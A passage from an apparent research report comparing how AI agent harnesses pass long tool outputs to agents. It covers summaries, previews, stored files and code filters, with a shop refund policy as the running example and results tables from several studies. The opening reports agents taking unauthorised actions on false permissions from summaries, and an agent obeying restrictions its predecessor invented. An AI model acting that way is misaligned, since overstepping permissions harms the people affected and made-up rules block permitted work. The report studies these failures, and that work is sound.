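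In one case, Ben Mehta approved a name change, then withdrew his approval. According to the summary, he had approved it provided a maintenance window was open. The second agent made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral text. Over two sets of replays, removing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. Chu decided to pool those sets after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing false restrictions had no significant effect in the test Chu had planned in advance.

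Both models are small, and larger ones may make fewer such errors. However, Chu cites a report by OpenAI on its own models in training, in which an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented.

Attaching the original passages to a summary might not fully solve the problem, because models seem to favour text they wrote themselves. In one of their simulations, Druck and Smith had a model answer a question from web references, turn an answer into an article, and replace one of the references with the article. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds. The model cited its own articles more often than their share of the references would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Across all versions of the experiment, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time.

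In a test with GPT-5.2 on questions such as which restaurants are best, about 3% of questions initially produced the same list of names in every answer. After just one self-written article replaced an original reference, the share rose to 22.8%. A control without self-written articles showed no such convergence.

An agent that receives a subagent's report along with the source passages might therefore give the report too much weight. Druck and Smith did not test this. They used full articles and open-ended web questions with no single right answer. They also found that models preferred their own writing to other AI-generated pages, so an agent might give less weight to a summary from a different model.

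### When a summary still wins

A summary can lose facts and still lead to fewer mistakes, because an agent can overlook a fact in a long raw output. Suppose a task depends on one fact. The summary keeps it with probability *r*, and the agent then uses it correctly with probability *a*. When the agent reads the raw output instead, it finds the fact and uses it correctly with probability *b*. The summary gives better results if

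*r* × *a* > *b*.

With *r* = 0.95, *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.90, the agent succeeds 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.2% of the time with the summary, slightly more often than the 90% with raw output. The two options are equal when the summariser keeps the fact *b* / *a* = 92.8% of the time. If the agent reads raw output more reliably, with *b* = 0.95, that threshold rises to 97.9%. These numbers are illustrative, but *b* may well be high for a document as short as the refund policy, since the evidence of harm from long outputs mostly concerns longer documents.

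Small losses add up when a task needs many facts. If an agent relies on ten independent summaries, the chance that all ten keep their facts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reading errors add up too, and once they are included, the agent would use all ten facts correctly 44% of the time with summaries and 35% of the time with raw outputs. But with raw output, an overlooked fact is still in the context window, where the agent may find it on a second look.

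Summarising can do worse than passing raw data when the same fact goes through several summaries in a row, for example when a subagent summarises what a summarising tool gave it. Each summary can lose the fact, but only the last agent has to use it. With these numbers, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.97 = about 92% after one summary and 0.95² × 0.97 = 87.5% after two, compared with 90% for raw output.

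The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The agent fails whenever the fact is missing. If it asks again or guesses correctly, summaries do better than the formula suggests.
- The summary adds nothing false. If it does, summaries do worse.
- All mistakes are equally costly. A false permission to delete a customer's records is much worse than an unnecessary request for approval.
- The ten summaries succeed or fail independently. A summariser that tends to skip annexes will lose several facts in some tasks and none in others, so all ten would survive more than 60% of the time.

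Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this condition in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*. In their version, a short message is better than the raw context if it saves the receiving agent more trouble than it causes by omitting information or presenting it in a form that is hard for the agent to use. They compared agents that received no message, the raw context, or a short message from another model, normally limited to 128 tokens. They scored how often the agent chose both the right target, such as a file, and the right action for its next step.

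| Agent | Benchmark | No message | Raw context | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ToolSandbox (multi-step tool use) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ContextBench | 60.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolSandbox | 65.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

On ContextBench, the small Qwen model did much worse with the raw context than with none, and the short message helped both agents. On ToolSandbox, the message hurt Qwen and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 compared with the raw context. Qwen's score also depended on which model wrote the messages. It scored 65.3% with messages from a much larger model and 91.7% with messages from a model its own size, which was slightly above its result with the raw context. Qwen's ToolSandbox figures cover only 72 steps.

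Xie and colleagues also gave identical messages to eight models on ContextBench. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 73.1% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 only 3.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 still identified the right target in 61.3% of cases, so it had received much of the information but usually chose the wrong action. In a related test, some of the wrong choices were to read a file when the benchmark's correct answer was an edit, though reading the file seems reasonable after seeing only a short message. A developer who switches agent models would therefore have to measure *a* and *b* again, even with the same summariser.

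## The case for storing the data and letting the agent ask for it

People who hold the third position accept the main objections to the other two, that raw output fills the context window and that summaries lose information. They would give the agent a preview or an outline, so that it reads about as little as it would with a summary but can still fetch the exact wording of any part.

This helps most when a conversation changes direction, for example when the customer only later mentions that her kettle has stopped heating. An agent with an outline already has the heading "Annex B: Defective goods" in its context window and can open the annex at that point.

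Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, calls this a "just in time" approach. The agent keeps short identifiers, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and uses them to load data when needed. Developers have built this in at least four ways, which differ in what selects the text and what information it has at that point.

### A setting for more or less detail

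In the simplest design, the agent chooses between a concise and a detailed version of the same result, as with the Slack tool described earlier. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests three levels of detail for a tool that looks up other tools: names only, names with descriptions, or full definitions.

The tool's author decides what each level contains before a customer asks anything. The agent only chooses the level, and for its first call it can base that choice only on the task and the tool's description. A concise version of the refund policy might give the main rule from each numbered section and skip the annexes. The agent could then ask for the detailed version, but it would get all 12,000 tokens because the setting doesn't let it request just one part.

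### Pages and line ranges

An agent can also request text by its position. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of a company's in-house system, describes a harness that lists the available files with their names, sizes and identifiers. The agent can load a whole file, read a section by giving its start and end, or convert a PDF or Word document to simplified text. One workflow, which compares documents attached to a ticket with similar existing ones, didn't work at all before the agent could do this. It now works "fairly well", though the developer gives no measurements.

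Here the agent selects the text, but at first it knows only the file's name and size. Anthropic argues that such details are informative. A file called test_utils.py probably has a different purpose in a folder of tests than in a folder of core code, and a timestamp can hint at relevance. That may be true of well-organised code, but an agent cannot infer from the number 541 what line 541 of a refund policy contains. An agent that reads the policy page by page reaches Annex B only if it keeps reading after finding the 30-day rule. One of the agents in *LOCA-bench* similarly stopped too early.

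Searching makes line numbers more useful. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, lets the agent search a stored output for a word or pattern. The search returns each matching line with its number and, by default, five lines on either side, so the agent can request a longer range around a promising match. This lets the agent select text by its content, but only if it guesses a word that the document uses.

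### A file with a preview

*Dynamic context discovery* (Katz, January 2026) says that the coding agent Cursor writes long outputs from commands and MCP tools to a file in full. The agent checks the end of the file with the standard command `tail` and reads more if it needs to. Katz objects to truncating the output because the missing part may contain something important.

*Context Management for Deep Agents* (Curme and Daugherty, 2026) describes a similar design in Deep Agents, an open-source harness from LangChain. Anthropic says Claude Code also saves oversized MCP results to disk. The two harnesses differ mainly in when they save results and what the agent sees first.

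| Harness | Which outputs it stores | What the agent sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Long outputs from commands and MCP tools | The end of the file, which it opens itself |
| Deep Agents | Results above 20,000 tokens | The file path and the first 10 lines |
| Strands Agents | Results above 2,500 tokens, by default | The first 1,000 tokens and a reference |
| Claude Code | MCP results above a default limit | A reference to the file |

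In Deep Agents and Strands Agents, the harness selects the preview by position, regardless of the question, and the agent decides from the preview whether to read on. This can go wrong with the refund policy, which at 12,000 tokens is long enough for Strands Agents to store. The 30-day rule is in Section 2, near the beginning, so the preview could well include it. The harness also adds an instruction: "Use the preview below if it answers your question." The 30-day rule appears to answer it, so an agent that followed the instruction would refuse the refund without opening the stored text. According to the toolkit's documentation, agents may miss an answer buried deep in a large result. Deep Agents has a higher limit and would have given the agent the whole policy.

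Some outputs are of little use in pieces. Anthropic found that Claude Code was saving database schemas and full file trees to disk because they exceeded a size limit that applied to every tool. Anthropic now lets a tool's author raise that tool's limit to as much as 500,000 characters.

The agent also has to be able to open the stored copy. Cursor's support team, replying to the forum bug report *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, confirmed that the built-in file reader couldn't handle MCP outputs over 100,000 characters. The suggested workaround was to filter the data inside the tool. Strands Agents deletes stored outputs after 20 rounds of the agent's loop unless the developer changes the setting. If a customer asked about her kettle again late in a long conversation, the agent might have a reference to a copy that no longer exists.

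### Code that filters the data

In the fourth design, the agent writes a program that fetches and processes the data, then reads only the program's output. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) calls this programmatic tool calling and illustrates it with a manager who wants to know which team members exceeded their travel budget last quarter.

1. The developer marks the tools that Claude's code may call.
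2. Claude writes a Python script that fetches the 20 team members, their expenses and the budget for each job level, then adds up the expenses and compares the totals with the budgets.
3. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and pauses whenever it needs data from a tool.
4. The developer's software runs the tool and returns the data to the script.
5. Claude receives only what the script prints, which is the two or three people who overspent.

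With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items would enter the context window, and Claude would have to add them up itself. Song and colleagues' agents made mistakes in calculations like this even when they had all the numbers.

Code can also move data between tools without changing it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that attaches a meeting transcript to a customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript and writes it out as input for the second tool, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script can copy the transcript directly. This addresses the earlier objection that truncation and summaries fail when a tool needs the complete output of another.

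The agent selects the data by writing a rule, usually before seeing any of it, so it may not notice if the rule is wrong. Anthropic's published script adds up every expense and compares the total with the travel limit. That works if the expense tool returns only travel costs. If the tool also returned the price of a laptop, the script could wrongly list the buyer as over the travel budget, and Claude would see the buyer's name and two totals but not the laptop purchase.

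Some systems give the agent more information about the stored data. QDash's *Tool Result Compression* describes an assistant for analysing measurements of quantum chips. For large datasets, the model receives about 1,000 characters containing the column names, the number of rows and some statistics, and the code it writes runs on the full data. This suits tables, but a similar description of the refund policy might be "text, 600 lines". A script would then have to search for particular words and could miss relevant text, just as the filter missed Annex B because it looked for "return".

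Anthropic considers the method less useful for quick lookups and for tasks where Claude should see all the intermediate results. Developers also have to secure and monitor the environment that runs the code.

### What the designs save

The companies that built these designs report the following results for tool outputs:

| Account | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Katz, on files | Fewer unnecessary summaries of the conversation, with no figure | Not reported |
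| Curme and Daugherty, on files and previews | No figure | Describes tests of whether agents can recover a fact, without scores |
| Anthropic, on just-in-time loading | No figure | Not reported |
| Anthropic, on programmatic tool calling | 37% fewer tokens on complex research tasks (43,588 to 27,297) | 25.6% to 28.5% on internal knowledge retrieval, and 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark for general assistants |

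Some larger savings in these accounts come from loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them, rather than from handling outputs differently. Katz reports a 46.9% cut in tokens from this, and Anthropic reports a 98.7% cut.

The strongest figures for tool outputs come from web search. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares Claude with and without code that filters search results before the model reads them. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, filtering raised accuracy from 33.3% to 46.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Opus 4.6. On DeepsearchQA, where the agent has to find every correct answer, the score rose from 52.6% to 59.4% for Sonnet and from 69.8% to 77.3% for Opus. DeepsearchQA is more relevant to Annex B because it penalises omissions.

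Across both benchmarks, the models used 24% fewer input tokens. But they had to write the filtering code, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 and rose for Opus 4.6. Filtering is the default in newer versions of the search tool, though Anthropic lets developers turn it off.

All of these figures come from companies testing their own products. The accuracy results are for code that filters data, so they don't show how well an agent does with a preview and a file. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls for more rigorous tests of whether memory systems, including this kind of storage, keep agents accurate over long tasks.

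Curme and Daugherty describe a test of recovery in which they plant a fact early in a conversation, force the harness to summarise the conversation, and then set a task that requires the fact. To pass, the agent has to search the saved history. This is a sensible check that the storage works, but the task itself makes the agent look for the fact, whereas a customer's question about a return period would not prompt it to look in Annex B.

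### The refund policy as an outline

Suppose the shop's policy has 600 lines of about 20 tokens each. The harness stores it and returns this outline, which takes up about 200 tokens with the instructions for requesting lines:

```
1. Scope                     lines 1-30
2. Returns                   lines 31-60
3. Payment of refunds        lines 61-150
4. Delivery                  lines 151-270
5. Gift cards                lines 271-360
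6. Overseas orders           lines 361-480
Annex A: Postage rates       lines 481-540
Annex B: Defective goods     lines 541-570
Annex C: Contact details     lines 571-600
```

Because the kettle is faulty, the agent requests lines 541 to 570. It receives 600 tokens of the shop's exact wording, including the 60-day rule, and grants the refund. The table compares this with the agent's other options.

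| What the agent reads | Tool calls | Tokens received | Likely answer on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 1 | 12,000 | Refund granted, unless it overlooks the annex |
| The outline, then Annex B | 2 | 800 | Refund granted |
| The outline, section 2, then Annex B | 3 | 1,400 | Refund granted |
| The outline, then section 2 | 2 | 800 | Refund refused |
| The outline, then every section, one at a time | 10 | 12,200 | Refund granted, unless it overlooks the annex |

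At the cached Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, 800 tokens cost about 0.8 cents over 20 requests, compared with 11.6 cents for the whole policy. The line-range call also adds a request to the model, which costs another 2.2 cents if the conversation is already 100,000 tokens long. The outline is still much cheaper, unless the agent opens one section after another.

Now suppose the shop had called the annex "Supplementary provisions". The agent opens "Returns", which looks like the obvious section, finds a clear 30-day rule and refuses the refund. It has made as many calls and read as many tokens as the agent that got the answer right, so an engineer who monitored only calls and costs would see no difference.

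A better outline could prevent this by including the first line of each section, which would take about 180 more tokens. Annex B might begin "Customers may send back defective goods within 60 days." The agent could also search the policy for "days". If the word appeared in eight separate places, Strands Agents' default setting would return 88 lines, or about 1,760 tokens, including both rules. But a search for "faulty" would find nothing if the annex only used the word "defective".

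Ordinary software can extract the policy's headings, but many tool outputs, such as logs and email threads, have none. If a model writes the outline instead, it has to select what to mention, and it can leave out something like the annex, just as a summariser can.

### What the agent has to do

The third position requires the agent to notice that something is missing, ask for it, and open the right part of the stored data. Anthropic acknowledges that exploring data this way is slower than retrieving it in advance, and that an agent without proper guidance can chase dead ends or miss key information.

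The company has since become more confident. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes Claude Code as "very competent" at loading the right context at the right time. Anthropic moved some instructions, such as those for code review, out of the main prompt and into files that the agent opens when it needs them. As part of a wider simplification, it cut more than 80% of the prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But an agent reviewing code has an obvious reason to open a file about code review, while the support agent has less reason to open "Supplementary provisions" once it has found a return period.

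The formula from the previous section can include these steps. Suppose the agent notices the gap with probability *n*, then asks with probability *k*, then opens the right part with probability *p*, and finally uses the fact correctly with probability *a*. On-demand delivery gives better results than raw output if

*n* × *k* × *p* × *a* > *b*,

where *b* is again the chance that the agent finds and uses the fact in the raw output. With *n*, *k* and *p* all at 0.95 and *a* at 0.97, the agent succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 90% for raw output and 92% for a summary in the earlier example. To match raw output, it would have to get each of the first three steps right about 97.5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they allow only one attempt. An agent that opens the wrong section can try another, as long as it realises that the first one didn't settle the question.

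## Whether agents do better with full or reduced output

The formulas in the last two sections used invented success rates. Several research groups have measured real ones by giving agents the same tasks with full and with reduced text. Most of them shortened the agent's history, so their results are only indirect evidence about what a tool should return. The experiments on web pages, search results and database descriptions give more direct evidence.

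### When the history outgrows the context window

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change how it managed the history and leave everything else alone. They ran it with four models: three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software, which the agent has to fix. They compared five strategies:

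- **No management.** The run ends with an error when the history exceeds the context window.
- **Elision.** The harness replaces old tool outputs with stubs and discards the originals.
- **Elision with recall.** The harness keeps the originals, and the agent has a tool for reopening them.
- **Summarising.** A separate call to the same model condenses the older messages.
- **A staged mix.** The harness uses elision with recall when the history reaches 60% of the usable window, and summarises if it still reaches 85%.

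The table gives the success rate on SWE-bench Verified at each window size, averaged over the four models.

| Strategy | 32K tokens | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 48.1% |
| Elision | 44.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Elision with recall | 45.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Summarising | 46.3% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Staged mix | 45.7% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

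The managed strategies led by an average of 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the lead shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

Overflow explains most of this. At 32,000 tokens, 78.7% of the unmanaged SWE-bench runs ran out of context, while no managed run did. The managed agents solved about 45.6% of the tasks. If the runs that overflowed would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate, overflow alone would have lowered the unmanaged solve rate by 0.787 × 45.6 = 35.9 points, almost exactly the measured gap. At 128,000 tokens, 8.7% of unmanaged runs overflowed, and the same calculation gives 4.4 points, which is more than the gap. The estimate is rough, since the tasks that overflow are probably harder than average, but it suggests that a less cluttered context had little or no benefit.

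The records of individual runs fit this explanation. At 32,000 tokens, most unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the code it had to change. Managed runs lasted longer, but agents in both groups were doing much the same things at any given step.

The gains varied by model. At 128,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron still gained about six points from having its history managed, which was statistically significant, while Mistral and the smallest Nemotron each gained less than half a point. With managed histories, the agents' success rate was about five points lower at 32,000 tokens, where the history was reduced more heavily, than at 128,000.

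Keeping the originals for recall made little difference to accuracy. Across 32 comparisons between elision with and without recall, the version with recall did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in three, and scored 0.36 points lower on average. Agents rarely used recall when it was offered, calling it 0.54 times per task at 32,000 tokens and 0.007 times at 128,000. In 36 of the 64 settings, they never called it. The smallest Nemotron made nearly all the calls. In the setting where it used recall most, at 4.3 calls per task, it scored 3.4 points lower than with elision alone.

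This is a weaker argument against recoverable storage than it looks. A coding agent that has lost the contents of a source file can usually read the file again and get the current version, so it may have had little need for an archive of old outputs. An agent that had lost a one-off reply from a supplier would need an archive more.

Fan and colleagues also cut each tool output at 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens, in every condition, so even the one without management wasn't fully raw. The shop's 12,000-token refund policy would have lost its second half, including Annex B, under all five strategies.

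### When there is room to spare

If overflow accounts for most of the benefit, agents with large context windows should gain little accuracy from a shorter history. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested agents with larger context windows, also on SWE-bench Verified. They used an existing harness, SWE-agent, and windows of 122,000 tokens for Qwen3-32B, 256,000 for Qwen3-Coder 480B and one million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They allowed up to 250 turns per task, each consisting of the model's reasoning, a tool call and the output.

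The masking strategy elides all but the last ten tool outputs. Once 31 turns have accumulated, the summarising strategy condenses the oldest 21 and leaves the last ten unchanged. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
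| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by half or more in four of the five set-ups. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so removing old outputs saved a lot. Summarising saved about as much but needed extra model calls, and agents never solved significantly more tasks with it than with masking.

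The effect on accuracy was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was Gemini in thinking mode, which lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither strategy significantly reduced solve rates, but their table marks both drops as significant. With thinking off, the same model did slightly better with a shorter history. Overflow probably doesn't explain either result, since the model's window holds one million tokens. There therefore seems to be no general rule about whether shortening the history raises or lowers accuracy when the full text fits.

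In some of Fan and colleagues' runs, however, management raised costs. With a 32,000-token window, the largest Nemotron model cost $0.26 per task without management and $1.45 with the staged mix. Most of the cheaper runs had failed early.

Masking also keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so if the agent wrote "Annex B allows 60 days for defective goods" after reading the policy, it still has that rule after the policy is removed. If a tool returns a summary that omits Annex B, the agent can't note the rule in the first place.

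### Teaching a summariser what to keep

The summarisers in those two experiments followed fixed instructions. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ACON*, looked for better ones by studying failures:

1. They ran an agent on training tasks with the full text and again with compressed text.
2. They picked out the tasks that the agent completed with the full text but failed with the compressed text.
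3. A language model compared the two versions of each failed task and described what the compression had lost.
4. The model used these descriptions to rewrite the summariser's instructions.
5. In a second pass, it looked at tasks that had succeeded with compressed text, worked out which information the agent had used, and shortened the instructions' idea of what to keep.

The method changes only the summariser's instructions, so it also works with commercial models that developers can't retrain. Kang and colleagues tested it on office work, tasks across several apps, and sets of questions that the agent had to answer together. It reduced the largest context agents needed by 26% to 54%, and agents completed more tasks than with earlier compression methods. Smaller agent models improved by 20% to 46%, depending on the benchmark. With GPT-4.1, a larger model, it mainly shortened the context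 while accuracy stayed about the same.

One version of ACON compresses each new output before the agent reads it, which is much closer to what a summarising tool does. The summariser receives the agent's history as well as the output, so its input would include the fact that the customer's kettle had stopped heating. The headline figures don't show how much of the improvement came from compressing single outputs.

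Compression makes agents fail at some tasks they can otherwise do. The second step of the method relies on such failures, which Kang and colleagues needed to train the summariser. They write that there is "no guarantee" that a summariser will keep the details a task requires.

### Reducing a page before the agent reads it

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) tests this more directly with an agent that uses websites. Its harness divides a page into sections and writes a one-sentence summary of each. The model picks the sections that seem relevant to its task, extracts details from their full text, and condenses those details into a paragraph, which it uses to choose its next action. The method combines an outline with a summary, and the model knows the task at every step.

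On 165 web tasks, the open model GLM-4-32B succeeded 58.8% of the time with this process. When the researchers gave it the page's full structure in a single prompt, success fell to 41.2%. The average prompt grew from 1,850 tokens to 8,793, and the model took 11.3 steps per task instead of 7.2. Success fell most on a site for managing an online shop's content, from 60.0% to 27.3%.

These prompts were shorter than the refund policy, so raw output can apparently do harm well below the lengths at which the models in *LongFuncEval* struggled. But the comparison changed other things too. The agent with the full page had a less detailed history, with only its past actions, and had to choose from every available action instead of a filtered list. GLM-4-32B is also a fairly small model, and Hwang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with GPT-5, which they tested only with the complete harness.

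The reduced version also used more tokens, 47.0 million in total compared with 36.0 million for the full pages, because the harness made many small calls to prepare each page. A developer who uses summaries to save money may end up spending more.

Tasks that depend on exact wording favour reductions that keep files or lines whole. Many coding agents edit a file by quoting the passage to be replaced, and the edit fails if the quotation doesn't match. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) finds that compression which drops individual tokens damages these passages, while retrieving fragments often misses files that need changes. It recommends choosing the right files first, showing them whole, and cutting complete lines if the text is still too long. Once the right files had been chosen, a compressor designed for code did as well as showing whole files. Agents might recover from a bad compression by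 reopening the file, but the experiments didn't allow this.

### Results in the context window or in a file

In the 116-question experiment described earlier, Sen and colleagues also measured how the extra step in on-demand delivery affects accuracy. They compared putting search results straight into the context window (inline delivery) with saving them to a file that the agent then had to read or search. They did this for keyword search and for vector search, which finds passages with a similar meaning even if they use different words. Each of the table's ten rows is a pair of a model and a harness, and each cell gives accuracy with inline delivery and then with a file.

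| Model | Harness | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Researchers' own | 93.1% → 80.2% | 83.6% → 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7% → 68.1% | 75.0% → 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Researchers' own | 83.6% → 83.6% | 76.7% → 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 55.2% → 37.1% | 44.0% → 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Researchers' own | 89.7% → 87.1% | 81.9% → 75.0% |
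| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 93.1% → 55.2% | 75.9% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Researchers' own | 91.4% → 79.3% | 82.8% → 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9% → 81.0% | 75.0% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Researchers' own | 86.2% → 85.3% | 62.9% → 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 87.1% → 68.1% | 67.2% → 74.1% |

With keyword search, nine of the ten pairs lost accuracy when the results moved to a file and one stayed the same. The average loss was 11.3 points, although two of the nine losses amounted to a single question. With vector search, five pairs lost accuracy and five gained, and the average hardly changed.

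Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents fail to find the file, open it and use its contents in an answer. They didn't analyse the agents' individual steps, so this remains a guess. It would fit the keyword search results in the table, where the researchers' own harness lost 5.7 points on average and the companies' harnesses lost 16.9. The agent in the researchers' harness may have lost less because it could still use the fifteen passages supplied at the start.

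The exact sizes of these effects may be unreliable, because a second experiment in the same paper appears to repeat the inline keyword condition with all the conversations included, and gets very different scores. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scores 94.0% instead of 76.7%, and Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI scores 70.7% instead of 87.1%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With the second set of scores, Flash-Lite's loss from file delivery would shrink from 19 points to less than three, while Opus's would grow from about nine to 26. Codex has no second inline score, so its fall from 93.1% to 55.2% depends on one measurement of each condition.

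McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, found a gain for some models. His agents wrote database queries for a retail company, so they needed to know how the database was organised. They either had the full description, about 6,000 tokens, in the prompt or could search and read it in files. The files included an overview of the tables, much like the outline of the refund policy. A query counted as correct if its results matched the expected ones almost exactly.

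Files raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.8% for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it from 72.3% to 64.6% for open models. Among the open models, Qwen3-32B lost 21.9 points and Llama 4 Maverick lost 13.9, while Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout gained less than a point. McMillan thinks the difference may come from how much the models were trained to use tools.

Searching can also use more tokens than reading. With the files, Claude models used about 900 to 2,600 tokens, but the open models used 3,700 to 37,800, so some used far more than the 6,000 tokens in the whole description. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something in an unfamiliar file format, compared with three in a common one. It kept trying patterns from familiar formats. These results cover one run of 100 queries on a single database, and the Claude models used different software in the file condition.

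Files have a clearer advantage when the data is too large for the context window. McMillan's Claude agents could still find the right tables in a database of 10,000 tables, as long as he split its description into files covering about 250 tables each. He didn't test whether they could then write correct queries. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) let coding agents use files to organise and search text collections of up to three trillion tokens, three million times the size of a one-million-token context window. Their agents did 17.3% better on average than the best published results, but those results came from other systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using files.

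### Whether the agent can look it up again

A coding agent can reopen a file, but a support agent can't retrieve a customer's first message after the harness has deleted it. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, designed an experiment around this difference. In each short, artificial task, the agent saw a fact early on and later had to choose it from ten options. One harness kept the full history and another dropped the oldest turns once the history exceeded 24,000 tokens. In half of the tasks, the agent could take an extra step to see the fact again.

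| Model | History | Fact could be looked up again | Fact could not be looked up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Full | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Oldest turns dropped | 100% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Full | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Oldest turns dropped | 100% | 0% |

Each cell covers 200 tasks in which the harness had dropped the fact by the time the agent needed it. The near-zero scores only confirm that the experiment worked, since an agent can't use a fact it has permanently lost. The perfect score in the other column is the informative result. Both models looked up the missing fact, almost always with a single extra step.

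When the models couldn't recover the fact, GPT-6 Luna nearly always picked one of the ten options anyway and was right about as often as random guessing would be, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never picked one. Both get a low score, but in a shop, a made-up return period does more damage than no answer.

Asking the model to write down what it might need helped only a little, raising GPT-6 Luna's success from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact it needed in 21.5% of tasks, and whenever they did, it used the fact correctly. Summaries of the old turns, combined with notes, worked much better for facts the agent had worked out from clues (92% success) than for facts it had been shown (43%). Lencevicius treats this comparison as exploratory. If it holds more widely, summaries and notes would work less well for details like Annex B, which an agent sees once and doesn't have to work out.

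With GPT-6 Luna, dropping old turns also cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping them, despite using 10% to 16% fewer tokens, because each cut lost much of the discount for cached text. Lindenbauer and colleagues' agents had much longer histories, which may be why trimming them saved money.

Lencevicius also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent has to discover each game's rules by playing. The model averaged 9.2 points out of 100 with a harness that dropped the oldest turns and 63.1 with one that summarised them. A summary can preserve a rule the agent has already discovered, so the agent doesn't have to discover it again. But only one run counted for each game and harness, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. He also chose games in which the harness was already known to matter.

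If a harness keeps a log, an agent can recover information that would otherwise be lost permanently. *PRO-LONG* (2026) keeps such a log for agents playing the same games. It distinguishes "accessed" information, which is in the agent's context window, from information that is only "accessible" through its tools.

### Why the results differ

The largest effects occur because the full text doesn't fit in the context window, so an agent given the full text stops or never sees most of the data, while one given reduced text can continue. The refund policy fits easily into a modern context window, so the 35.7-point lead for managed histories is barely relevant to it. The lead would be more relevant to a shop that used a small model with a 32,000-token window, which three documents as long as the policy would overflow.

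Once the text fits in the context window, performance seems to depend a lot on whether the harness or the model selects what to read. GLM-4-32B did much better when its harness led it through a page section by section. Qwen3-32B, a model of about the same size, did much worse when it had to search files on its own. Both had less to read than with the full text, but only Qwen had to decide what to search for. A weaker model may therefore benefit from shorter text but still do poorly with on-demand delivery. Stronger models can often handle the searching, but they have less to gain because they also have less trouble with the full text. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison across different tasks and harnesses, and no one has tested it directly.

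The remaining difference is whether the agent has a reason to look for the missing information. In Lencevicius's tasks, the agent reached a question that it plainly couldn't answer without the missing fact, and that prompted it to look. The support agent could also call the tool again, since the shop still has the refund policy, but nothing prompts it to do so because the 30-day rule seems to answer the customer's question.

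## Whether agents open what has been held back

On-demand delivery only works if the agent asks for the text it needs. Sen and colleagues could only guess whether their agents had, but other researchers have checked agents' logs to see what the agents opened.

### A simulator's report, whole or as a table of contents

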